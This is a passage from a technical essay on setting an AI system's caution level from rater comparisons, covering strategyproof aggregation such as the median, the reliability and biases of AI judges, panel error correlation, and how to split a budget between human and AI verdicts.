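Asking each rater more than one question can help distinguish indifference from disagreement. If each rater answers once and the answers split evenly between two settings, the raters may be indifferent or may be divided between two strong opposing views. Repeating the question would separate these cases, because indifferent raters would often change their answers and committed ones would not. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some conditions on how preferences vary, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population. To use this result, the operator has to record which answers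 came from the same person.

### Averages, medians and exaggeration

Raters can vote strategically once they understand how the operator combines their answers, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes. Under the Borda rule, for example, a rater can help a favorite reply by voting against its strongest rival, even in comparisons with replies the rater likes less. Theorems about strategic voting establish what a rater could gain this way, but not how often raters try it.

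Suppose five raters have ideal caution settings of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80, and the operator uses the average of the ideals they report. If everyone reports honestly, the setting is 0.40. If the most cautious rater reports 1 instead of 0.80, the setting rises to 0.44, which is closer to what that rater wants. The rater with an ideal of 0.45 could get exactly that setting by reporting 0.70 while the others stay honest.

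If all five exaggerate as much as they can, three report 0 and two report 1, and the average is 0.40 again. But this average depends only on how many raters are on each side. It would still be 0.40 if the top two raters had wanted 0.45 and 0.46, although the honest average would then be 0.33.

The median of the honest reports is 0.30, and no rater can gain by lying. If the rater who wants 0.80 reports 1, the median stays at 0.30. This rater can move it only by reporting a number below 0.30, which moves it further from 0.80. Similarly, the raters who want less caution can only raise the median, and the middle rater already has the ideal setting. A rule is strategyproof if honesty is at least as good for each rater as any lie, whatever the others do.

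This argument requires each rater's utility to have a single peak. Suppose the rater who wants 0.80 likes a moderately cautious assistant least, even less than one with almost no caution. This rater can report 0, which moves the median to 0.25.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered the case when raters have single-peaked preferences and report only their ideal settings. He showed that any rule that is strategyproof, treats raters equally and never picks a setting that everyone would agree to change must take the median of the raters' reports, possibly with some fixed ballots added. There must be fewer fixed ballots than raters.

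Fixed ballots let an operator favor one end of the dial. If too little caution could harm people who aren't raters, the operator might add two fixed ballots at 1. The median would rise from 0.30 to 0.45, and lying still wouldn't help any of the five raters. The operator has to choose the fixed ballots without looking at the raters' reports.

### Exaggeration through comparisons

Raters who only compare settings can also exaggerate, by strategically voting for the more cautious setting every time, like the fixed voters in the last section. Take the group in which 80% want 0.30 and 20% want 0.80, with k = 8. Suppose the minority always votes for more caution when the dial is below 0.80 and for less when it is above.

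| Half-width | Setting if everyone is honest | Setting if the minority is strategic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

With the narrowest pairs, a fifth of the raters get exactly the setting they want. When raters are honest, narrow pairs are best at revealing average utility, because raters who care more vote more consistently on them. But a strategic rater can vote just as consistently without caring as much.

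If raters make no mistakes, each vote counts equally no matter how strongly the rater feels, and exaggerating no longer helps. Asking "too much or too little?" then leads to the median of the raters' ideal settings, and no one has to state a number.

With noisy raters, the operator can estimate each person's ideal setting separately and take the median of the estimates. Each estimate is less precise than a pooled one because it uses only that person's comparisons. If five raters share 2,500 comparisons with a half-width of 0.25, each estimate has a typical error of about 0.022. If they all wanted the same setting, the operator could pool their answers and the typical error would be 0.01.

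The estimation errors also create a small incentive to lie. Suppose the estimates of the other raters' ideals keep the median from falling below 0.30, and one rater wants exactly 0.30. If the operator overestimates this rater's ideal, the setting may rise, but an underestimate won't lower it. The rater would therefore do slightly better by answering as though they wanted a lower setting. The possible gain shrinks as the errors do, and a rater would need to know a lot about the others to achieve it.

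### What the median gives up

The median minimizes the total distance between the chosen setting and the raters' ideals. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (2020) credits this result to Procaccia and Tennenholtz, who studied where to build a facility on a street. For the five raters above, the total distance is 0.80 at the median and 0.90 at the average.

But if each rater's utility is a parabola, the loss grows with the square of the distance from their preferred setting, so the average setting is better than the median. With k = 8 for everyone, the mean utility loss is 0.188 at 0.40 and 0.228 at 0.30. According to *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013), the median can at worst double the total squared distance compared with the average. Only a strategyproof rule that uses randomness can have a better worst case.

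The loss has no such limit when some raters care much more than others. Suppose the rater who wants 0.80 has a curvature of 80 instead of 8, perhaps because an incautious reply could seriously harm them. The setting with the highest average utility is then 0.66, but the median is still 0.30. The five raters' total loss is more than three times as large at the median as at 0.66. To give this rater more weight, an operator would have to find out who cares most, and every rater would have a reason to claim that they do.

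### When the options are unrelated

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to influence a trained model. It describes each reply by a list of features and treats each rater's utility as a weighted sum of those features. The operator wants the highest average utility across raters.

One of their examples has two raters and two features, say, detail and warmth. The first rater values only detail and the second only warmth. Reply A scores 0.5 on both features, and reply B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. Total utility is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so the operator should choose A. But suppose the first rater answers as though they dislike warmth as much as they like detail. The apparent total for A falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so the operator chooses B, which raises the first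 rater's utility from 0.5 to 0.75.

Raters can manipulate Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that maximizes their total utility while allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, by voting strategically. Kleine Buening and colleagues found a similar weakness in MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to help the worst-off rater.

They also proved that one strategic rater can make Pessimistic Social Welfare fail almost completely. In their example, all but one of the raters want reply A, and the remaining rater gets a tiny benefit from reply B. B also has a feature that nobody cares about, but the lone rater claims to value it as strongly as the method allows. The other raters' preferences are individually weak, so this claim outweighs all of them combined. The method chooses B, and the group loses nearly all the utility it could have had.

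Making a method strategyproof has its own cost. With m raters and utilities from 0 to 1, Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that any strategyproof method has a worst-case shortfall in average utility of at least

(m − 1) / m.

This is 0.8 for five raters and 0.99 for 100, however many comparisons they make. In the worst case, the method achieves only 1/m of the best possible utility.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. If there are at least three options and voters may rank them in any order, a strategyproof rule without randomness must either always follow one particular voter or rule out all but one or two options before anyone votes. Suppose five raters each have a different favorite reply, worth 1 to them, and share a second choice worth almost 1. Every other reply is worth almost nothing to them. The shared second choice has a total utility of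 almost 5, but a rule that follows one rater picks that rater's favorite, which has a total of about 1.

Choosing the rater at random doesn't help here, because every favorite has the same low total. This method, called random dictatorship, is the main example of a strategyproof rule in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026).

### Why one dial is different

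The raters in that proof couldn't all have single-peaked preferences over the settings of a single dial. Suppose their shared second choice is 0.40, and two of them have favorites at 0.20 and 0.30. Because 0.30 lies between 0.20 and 0.40, the first rater must prefer 0.30 to 0.40. So 0.40 can't be the first rater's second choice, and 0.30 can't be nearly worthless to that rater.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies only when voters may rank the options in any order, and single-peaked preferences over a dial's settings rule out most orders. If preferences are single-peaked, a rater who prefers a setting above the median can't gain by pretending to prefer one below it, so the median can be strategyproof without giving one rater all the power.

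With several dials, the operator can take the median on each one separately. Moulin left the case of two dimensions open. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) describes the strategyproof rules for this case when preferences are separable, meaning that a rater's ideal value on one dial doesn't depend on the others. Preferences over sampling temperature and the cut-off for unlikely words probably aren't separable, since the two settings can partly replace each other.

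Separate medians may also no longer minimize the total distance. For five raters and two dials, the total straight-line distance is at most 20% above the minimum, according to a bound quoted in *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Euclidean and Manhattan Space* (2020).

### An approximately strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply a similar idea to training a model from comparisons. Their method, the pessimistic median, has four steps:

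1. Estimate each rater's feature weights from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights for each rater.
3. Take the median across raters for each feature, which gives a range of plausible medians.
4. Choose the model behavior that does best under the least favorable medians in this range.

It avoids the impossibility result by assuming that the operator can adjust each feature independently, within fixed limits. Utility is a weighted sum of the features, so each rater wants every feature as high or as low as possible, and the operator chooses between the two by the sign of the median weight. If the operator knew the weights exactly, answering honestly would be every rater's best strategy.

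Because the operator has to estimate the weights, the method is only approximately strategyproof. With d features and n comparisons per rater, a rater can gain at most on the order of √(d/n) by lying, ignoring logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the bound. The bound is larger if the rater's comparisons provide little information about some of the behaviors the operator could choose.

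When all m raters are honest, the shortfall in average utility is at most of order

√(d/m) + m√(d/n).

The second term grows with the number of raters, so if that number doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons to keep the term constant.

More raters bring the result closer to the setting with the highest average utility, as the first term suggests, only if the median weight is close to the mean weight. The two can differ when preferences are skewed. Suppose 80% of raters mildly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and 20% like it strongly, with a weight of 1. The mean weight is 0.12, so average utility is highest with as much of the feature as possible. But the median is −0.1, so the method removes as much of the feature as it can, however many raters take part.

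## Are AI judges precise enough to replace human raters?

AI judgments are so cheap that random error need not limit a search. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) collected 60,000 judgments from five AI judges for about $157. At that price, 2,500 comparisons, each judged in both orders, would cost about $13. It is harder to establish whether the setting an AI judge ranks highest is also the one people like best.

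The usual argument for replacing human raters comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which found that strong language models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. But an agreement rate doesn't show how much of the disagreement is systematic.

### How often a judge changes its verdict

*The Coin Flip Judge?* repeatedly asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini the same questions, more than 10,000 times in total. Each judge compared two good answers of similar quality to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on that question. The median rate across questions was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight questions with a rate above 20%. Setting the judges' temperature to 0, which should remove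 chance from their choice of words, cut the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

The table shows how many repetitions a majority vote needed to match the verdict from all 50 trials.

| Questions | Repetitions for a 90% match | Repetitions for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 11 |
| Stable (under 10% of verdicts differ) | 1 | 3 |
| Unstable (10% or more differ) | 15 | More than 50 |

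Stronger judges also change their verdicts when they repeat a comparison. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts ten times at temperature 0. Its verdict changed between runs on ten of the prompts, but the same model won overall in every run. Han and Kim had three models judge the same 500 comparisons three times each. All three verdicts matched in 81% of comparisons for GPT-6 Luna, 87% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

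The changes tend to happen near ties, as a logistic response curve predicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used Jev, the model from the safety-filter example, to decide whether answers met given criteria. Over five passes, about 3% of its verdicts on one dataset changed at least once. For all of those verdicts, Jev's average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6.

Instability matters less for tuning than for marking a single answer, because an operator needs only the share of wins over many prompts, not a settled verdict on each pair of replies. Even if the 13.6% of verdicts that differed were random flips on top of the rater's usual noise, the operator would need only 1.9 times as many comparisons. Asking every question 11 times would require 11 times as many, so it's better to use the extra comparisons on new prompts.

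### What repetition recovers

The 95% in the table is agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, not with human raters. Repeating a comparison shows which answer the judge usually picks, but people may prefer the other one.

An AI judge can be very consistent between runs and still be swayed by things that shouldn't affect its verdict, such as the order of the answers. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for consistency between repeated runs on one benchmark, where 1 is perfect. But swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 18.9% of the items in that benchmark and 36.7% in a second. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less consistent on the first benchmark, at 0.958, but swapping the order changed only 3.8% of its verdicts there and 2.2% on the second.

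In *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), more samples also did little to bring a judge closer to a population's views. The judge's task was to predict what share of people would prefer each reply. Increasing the number of samples per question from 10 to 30 reduced the mean squared error of one model, Gemma-2-9B, only from 0.125 to 0.122. Training the model to predict the shares reduced the error to 0.076. The "people" were another language model playing different characters, so the gain with real people could be larger or smaller.

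The wording of the judge's instructions can also change its verdict. When *The Coin Flip Judge?* rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each majority came from only 20 trials. If an operator uses one wording throughout a search, any bias it causes becomes a systematic error. Rotating several wordings averages out the differences between their biases, but doesn't remove any bias they share.

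### Taste or quality?

Suppose a judge likes long replies. It would be useful to estimate this taste from the judge's answers and subtract it, but Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that comparisons alone can't reveal how strong it is. Leaving out the effect of order, their model is

log-odds of preferring a to b = (q_a − q_b) + c(x_a − x_b),

where q is a reply's true quality, x is its length and c is the strength of the taste. Now choose any number δ, add δx to the quality of every reply, and subtract δ from c. The two changes cancel in every comparison, so the model predicts exactly the same answers.

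For example, suppose reply A is short (x = 0) and replies B and C are long (x = 1). The judge prefers C to A 73% of the time, C to B 62% of the time and B to A 62% of the time. Two explanations fit these numbers equally well:

| Reply | Quality if the judge has no taste for length (c = 0) | Quality if the judge has a strong one (c = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| A (short) | 0 | 0 |
| B (long) | 0.5 | −0.7 |
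| C (long) | 1.0 | −0.2 |

C is the best reply under the first explanation, and A is the best under the second. The shift of b/k on the caution dial is hard to detect for the same reason.

Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of comparisons from real judges. They changed c by up to 1 in either direction and refitted the qualities each time. The fit never got worse, even in the largest sets, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

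A statistical correction for length therefore has to assume something, typically that length and quality are unrelated. Where that is false, the correction removes real differences in quality from the scores. In one set of machine-written summaries, people tended to rate the longer ones higher. The method found 52% of the best summaries without the length correction and 43% with it.

A different experiment can separate the judge's taste from quality. The operator writes the same content twice, once briefly and once with empty elaboration, and has the judge compare the two versions. Quality cancels out of the comparison, so the judge's answers measure c directly. Like the corrections for human raters, this works only for features that can change independently of caution.

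### Cheap and frontier judges

Xu and colleagues also measured how strongly 15 judges favored elaboration. They built sets of 30 answers to factual questions, each mixing true and false statements, and added empty elaboration to some answers regardless of accuracy. This made quality and elaboration unrelated, so it was reasonable to estimate c. The table lists six of the judges and the share of the five best answers that a simple ranking based on each judge's verdicts identified.

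| Judge | Taste for elaboration (c) | Best answers found |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.78 | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.05 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 93% |

The estimates for the cheap judges may be too low. A taste of 0.98 implies that GPT-4o-mini would choose the elaborated one of two equally good answers 73% of the time, but in a separate test it did so every time.

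The taste was weak or absent in most of the frontier judges, but the evidence is limited. Xu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on one set of answers, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three sets each. The answers also differed in how many facts they got right, so a capable judge could compare them on accuracy. Taste can have more influence on judgments of tone or caution.

### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

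Han and Kim tested newer judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two anonymous AI systems. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results. Five judges re-judged 4,000 of the users' comparisons, covering 33 pairings of nine systems. Each judge saw the replies in both orders, and if its two verdicts conflicted, the comparison counted as a tie.

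People had a clear favorite, with a win rate of at least 60%, in 23 of the pairings. For each of these, Han and Kim drew random samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts to find the smallest size at which at least 95% of the samples gave the same winner as the full set of human votes.

| Source | 25 were enough | 50 were needed | 100 were needed | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
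| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (each) | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

When Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed with people about the winner, they needed fewer verdicts than people did to identify it. This is probably because each human vote comes from a different user with different tastes, while a judge applies the same standards throughout. The other three judges often failed to identify the system people preferred, no matter how many verdicts were collected. In those pairings, the judge either favored the other system or split its verdicts almost evenly.

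The larger models agreed with voters less than Haiku and Flash-Lite did. Compared with voters, Opus gave systems from its own developer, Anthropic, scores that were 10 percentage points higher, and systems from Alibaba scores that were 19 points lower. Luna favored Anthropic's systems by 25 points, although OpenAI makes Luna. (Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may partly explain its poor results.)

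The larger judges were not necessarily wrong. Han and Kim suggest that these judges may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but the study didn't test this. Before treating such a disagreement as an error, an operator has to decide whether the best setting is the one users prefer or the one that serves them best by some other standard.

The study also shows that a judge's agreement with people on single comparisons reveals little about the overall result. The five judges' median Cohen's kappa against individual votes was only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Flash-Lite scored 0.30, yet it picked the right winner in 22 of 23 pairings. People also disagree with each other. *The Coin Flip Judge?* cites an earlier figure of 66% agreement between people on Chatbot Arena.

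### Why panels disappoint

Using a panel of different judges might seem to solve the problem, since one judge's taste could offset another's. But a panel helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. By the survey formula used earlier for annotators, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes, and never more than 1/ρ, however large the panel.

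In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

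The panel of nine AI judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent. On two other tasks, the best single judge was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although an operator would need human labels to know which judge was best. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

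Several votes from one judge are worth even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by Qwen3 judges on a benchmark of misleading answers, which makes five votes worth just over one independent vote. With the smallest Qwen3 model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. For MiniMax judges the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71, which makes five votes worth about 1.3. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

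*SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping. The panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but it did better than any single combination. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found a smaller difference, with correlations of 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the two judges in each of the three most similar pairs came from different companies.

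A mistake that judges share is hard to notice because their agreement makes the panel look confident. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) call this "correlation collapse" in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, the majority vote of their 17 judges disagreed with the human label 34% of the time. Their risk score needs no human labels and is based partly on how much the verdicts change when the order or instructions change. In the half of the comparisons with the lowest risk scores, the error rate was 19.5%. The score helps an operator decide which verdicts to trust, but leaving out the risky comparisons could bias a search if those comparisons favor one end of the dial.

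To tune a system, the operator needs to know what share of people prefer each setting, which a majority verdict doesn't show. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) measured how well the vote split in a panel of AI judges matched the split among 100 people. On three language tasks, 32 judges were about as accurate as asking 2.3 to 3.8 people per item. With unlimited judges of the same kind, that figure would rise to 4.0 at most. On a set of possibly toxic comments, a different panel of 32 was only as accurate as asking 1.5 people.

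These figures are for single items, but a search averages over many prompts. On the three language tasks, at most 11% of the panel's squared error came from a bias that was the same on every item. The rest varied between items, so much of it could average out over enough prompts.

### A taste that follows the dial

The direction of a judge's errors can therefore matter more than their number. For example, suppose two judges compare replies on the original caution dial, with k = 8, the best setting at 0.40 and symmetric pairs with a half-width of 0.25. One randomly reverses 30% of the answers people would give. The other changes only 6%, but always in favor of the more cautious reply.

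| Judge's errors | Agreement with people | Setting reached | Comparisons for a random error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In random directions | 70% | 0.40 | 15,600 |
| Always toward caution | 94% | 0.46 | About 2,500 |

An operator who picked the judge with the higher agreement would get the worse setting. Unbiased human raters would reach a typical error of 0.06 after about 70 comparisons, so those 70 answers would give as accurate a setting as any number of answers from the second judge.

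A judge's preference for elaborate replies could cause this kind of error. Suppose that on a fifth of the prompts, the less cautious setting produces a padded reply and the more cautious one a terse refusal, while on the rest the two replies are equally elaborate. If the judges otherwise answered like the dial's usual rater, the preference that Xu and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B would move the setting from 0.40 to 0.32. GPT-4o-mini's preference would move it to 0.35, and GPT-5.1's would move it by less than 0.01.

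A judge's preference does no harm if it is the same at every setting, as with politeness in the earlier example. Han and Kim found a preference for Anthropic's systems in Opus's judgments. This preference distorts comparisons between companies, but it cancels out when an operator tunes one system, unless that system's style changes with the setting.

Better agreement with people therefore helps but isn't enough. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, says that its judge, trained on millions of human votes, predicts people's preferences 8–10% more accurately than frontier models do. That figure doesn't show whether the remaining errors lean toward one end of a particular dial. To find out, an operator can have people and the judge compare the same pairs of settings and see whether the judge picks the more cautious setting more often than people do. The results can also supply a correction,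 as the next section explains.

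## How should a fixed budget be spent?

More comparisons reduce the random error but not the error floor. An operator with a fixed budget therefore has to decide how many comparisons to use for finding the best setting and how many for measuring the raters' bias.

### Both errors in one formula

If the floor is F and the random error after n comparisons has variance v/n, then

mean squared error = F² + v/n.

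The total error in the table is the square root of this. For the original caution dial with a half-width of 0.25, v is 1/(k²h²) = 0.25. The floor is 0.05, the shift that a preference for caution caused in an earlier example.

| Comparisons | Random error alone | Total error | Total error if half the comparisons measure the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
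| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.052 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.010 |

The random error equals the floor at n = v/F² comparisons, which is 100 here. Beyond that, the floor makes up most of the error, so going from 400 comparisons to 10,000 only reduces the total from 0.056 to 0.050.

The last column assumes that the operator measures the bias with pairs of equally good replies that lie 0.5 apart on the dial, as described earlier. Then m answers measure the shift with a variance of v/m. If the operator spends half the budget on these pairs and subtracts the measured shift, the floor disappears and the mean squared error is

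v/(n/2) + v/(n/2) = 4v/n.

This is smaller than F² + v/n when n is greater than 3v/F², or 300 comparisons. Measuring the bias is worthwhile above 75 comparisons with a floor of 0.10, and above 1,875 with a floor of 0.02. The operator has to guess the floor in advance.

Answers about equally good pairs may also cost more, because experts have to find the pairs. If each answer costs c times as much as an ordinary comparison, the break-even budget becomes (c + 2√c)v/F². For c = 10, that budget would pay for about 1,630 ordinary comparisons.

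### Correcting AI verdicts with human answers

If an AI judge does most of the comparing, human answers can reveal its bias. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a large number of AI verdicts with a small number of human answers. The judge compares two settings on N prompts, and people compare them on n of those prompts, chosen at random. The estimate of the share of people who would prefer the more cautious setting is

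(people's share on n prompts) + λ × (judge's share on all N − judge's share on the same n).

λ sets the weight given to the judge's verdicts. If the judge is biased toward caution by a constant amount, the bias cancels out in the subtraction.

Suppose the operator is testing a symmetric pair of settings centered on 0.46. The judge picks the more cautious setting on 50% of 2,000 prompts, so 0.46 is right according to the judge. On the 100 prompts that people also answered, the judge picks the more cautious setting 52% of the time and people pick it 46% of the time. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 46% + 0.6 × (50% − 52%) = 44.8%, which is 5.2 points below 50%. Each point corresponds to about 0.01 on this dial, so the operator should lower the setting by about 0.05.

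Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's answers, and σ² the variance of a single human answer. With the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

(σ²/n) × [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)].

With N AI verdicts, n human answers therefore give the same precision as n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)] human answers without a judge. If the correlation ρ is 0.6, 100 human answers are equivalent to 100/0.64, or about 156, with unlimited AI verdicts, and to about 152 with 2,000 verdicts.

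A correlation of 0.6 means 80% agreement if both options win equally often, and real judges may not reach that. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% of 39,716 human choices between chatbot replies. That implies a correlation of about 0.37, at which 100 human answers plus the judge's verdicts would give about the same precision as 116 human answers alone. Tuning can lower the correlation further. If people are evenly split on every prompt, no judge can predict individual answers better than chance. The judge's verdicts help only if people tend to prefer caution on some prompts and boldness on others.

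Extra AI verdicts can't make up for a low correlation (ρ) between AI verdicts and human answers. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, showed that matching the precision of 200 human answers takes at least 200 × (1 − ρ²) human answers, however many AI verdicts the operator adds. When ρ is about 0.84 (ρ² = 0.7), the minimum is 60, and 65 human answers are about enough if the operator adds 2,000 AI verdicts. When ρ is 0.6, the minimum is 128.

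The best mix also depends on prices. Minimizing the variance for a fixed cost gives

n/N = √[(1 − ρ²)/ρ² × (price of an AI verdict)/(price of a human answer)].

If a human answer costs 100 times as much as an AI verdict and the correlation between them is 0.6, the operator should buy about 7.5 verdicts per human answer. This costs 26% less than getting the same precision from human answers alone. Researchers can easily buy too few of the expensive answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which derives a similar square-root rule, collected expensive reference labels for 5% of its prompts when about 17% would have been best.

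### How the corrections have performed

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, using two AI judges and three pairings of AI systems. They gave the method a random tenth of the human votes, about 45 per pairing. Over 1,000 repetitions, they counted how often a 90% interval contained the win rate from all the votes. In three of the six cases, intervals based only on the judge's verdicts never contained it. The corrected intervals contained it about 90% of the time but were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The standard formula gives an interval about 25 points wide from 45 human votes alone, so the correction removed the judges' bias but did not reduce the number of human votes needed.

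A simpler method may capture most of the benefit. The operator sorts the prompts into groups by the judge's score, asks people about a proportional share of each group, and averages their answers. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three collections of human preferences. Sorting into ten groups reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 38%. Adding the best possible linear correction reduced the remaining error by only 1.0% to 3.5%.

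Corrections can fail badly if the operator measures the judge's errors in one situation and applies them in another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions, where the better one was ahead by 4.8 percentage points. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put the better one 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the judge, and the intervals excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model got the order right but put the lead at 13 to 15 points, and most of its intervals missed the true value. The judges were only slightly better than chance at marking one model's answers. An operator tuning a dial should collect new human answers for each pair of settings, because the judge's bias may differ between pairs.

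The standard method also assumes that earlier answers don't influence which comparisons come next. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* by dividing each human answer's contribution by the probability of choosing that comparison. In simulations, their method cut costs by up to 53% without losing precision. They also proved that some random sampling has to continue unless the judge is perfect.

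*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and discarding its verdicts if ρ² is below 0.2. For the GPT-5.2 verdicts above, ρ² is only about 0.14. Arawjo also advises collecting at least 30 human labels on randomly chosen items and using separate data to improve the judge's instructions. The correction is needed even when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations with 5-point ratings, tests on uncorrected scores gave the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several standard measures.

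### More raters or more answers from each?

Suppose raters' ideal settings differ from one another with a standard deviation of τ. If R raters give m answers each, the variance of the estimated average ideal is

τ²/R + v/(Rm).

With τ = 0.1 and 1,000 answers in total, the typical error is 0.035 with ten raters, 0.019 with 100 and 0.016 with 1,000. If recruiting raters is free, spreading the same number of answers over more raters always reduces the error. If recruiting and training one rater costs as much as c answers, the best number of answers per rater is √(cv)/τ, which is ten when c = 4.

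An analysis that ignores differences between raters will underestimate how many to use. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for each rater's behavior across items raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

As with panels of AI judges, new raters don't remove a bias they share with the old ones. In a theoretical model from *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias only as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Recruiting people with different backgrounds or training would help more than recruiting more people like the current raters.

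*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of emotion labels, and its results support the earlier advice to spread answers over many prompts. In all 15 tests, spreading a fixed number of labels over many items gave better results than concentrating them on a few. A second extra label on the same item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first.

### What a pilot can settle

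The operator needs a rough location for the best setting and an estimate of the curvature k before choosing a half-width. On the caution dial, 200 comparisons can provide both, with 100 comparing 0 with 0.5 and 100 comparing 0.5 with 1. Unbiased raters would choose the more cautious setting about 65% of the time in the first pair and 20% in the second.

The log-odds of these shares are 0.6 and −1.4. A straight line between them crosses zero at a midpoint of 0.40, which is the estimated best setting. The log-odds fall by 2 as the midpoint moves by 0.5, a rate of 4 per unit. Under the logistic curve this rate is 2kh, so k is 8. The typical errors are 0.04 for the estimated setting and 1.3 for k.

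A pilot this small can't measure how lopsided the utility curve is, so a half-width of 0.2 is a reasonable compromise for the next few hundred comparisons. It is nearly the best choice if the curve is as lopsided as in the earlier example. If the curve is a parabola, the random error is only a quarter larger than with a half-width of 0.25.

Basing detailed decisions on a small pilot is risky. Liu and colleagues used a fifth of the labels as a pilot to decide how to distribute the rest among groups of answers from 19 question-answering systems. For all 19 systems, the error was larger than when the judge's scores alone determined the distribution. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 75% to 91% of the time, because the pilot's results affected both which labels the researchers collected and how much each one counted.

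### When to stop

An operator can stop when the interval around the setting is narrower than any difference that matters in use. With a half-width of 0.25, the 95% interval on the caution dial extends about 0.98/√n in each direction. About 100 comparisons are therefore enough if only errors above 0.10 matter, and about 385 if errors above 0.05 matter. The interval covers only random error, so the operator should also stop once its width is well below the suspected floor set by systematic error.

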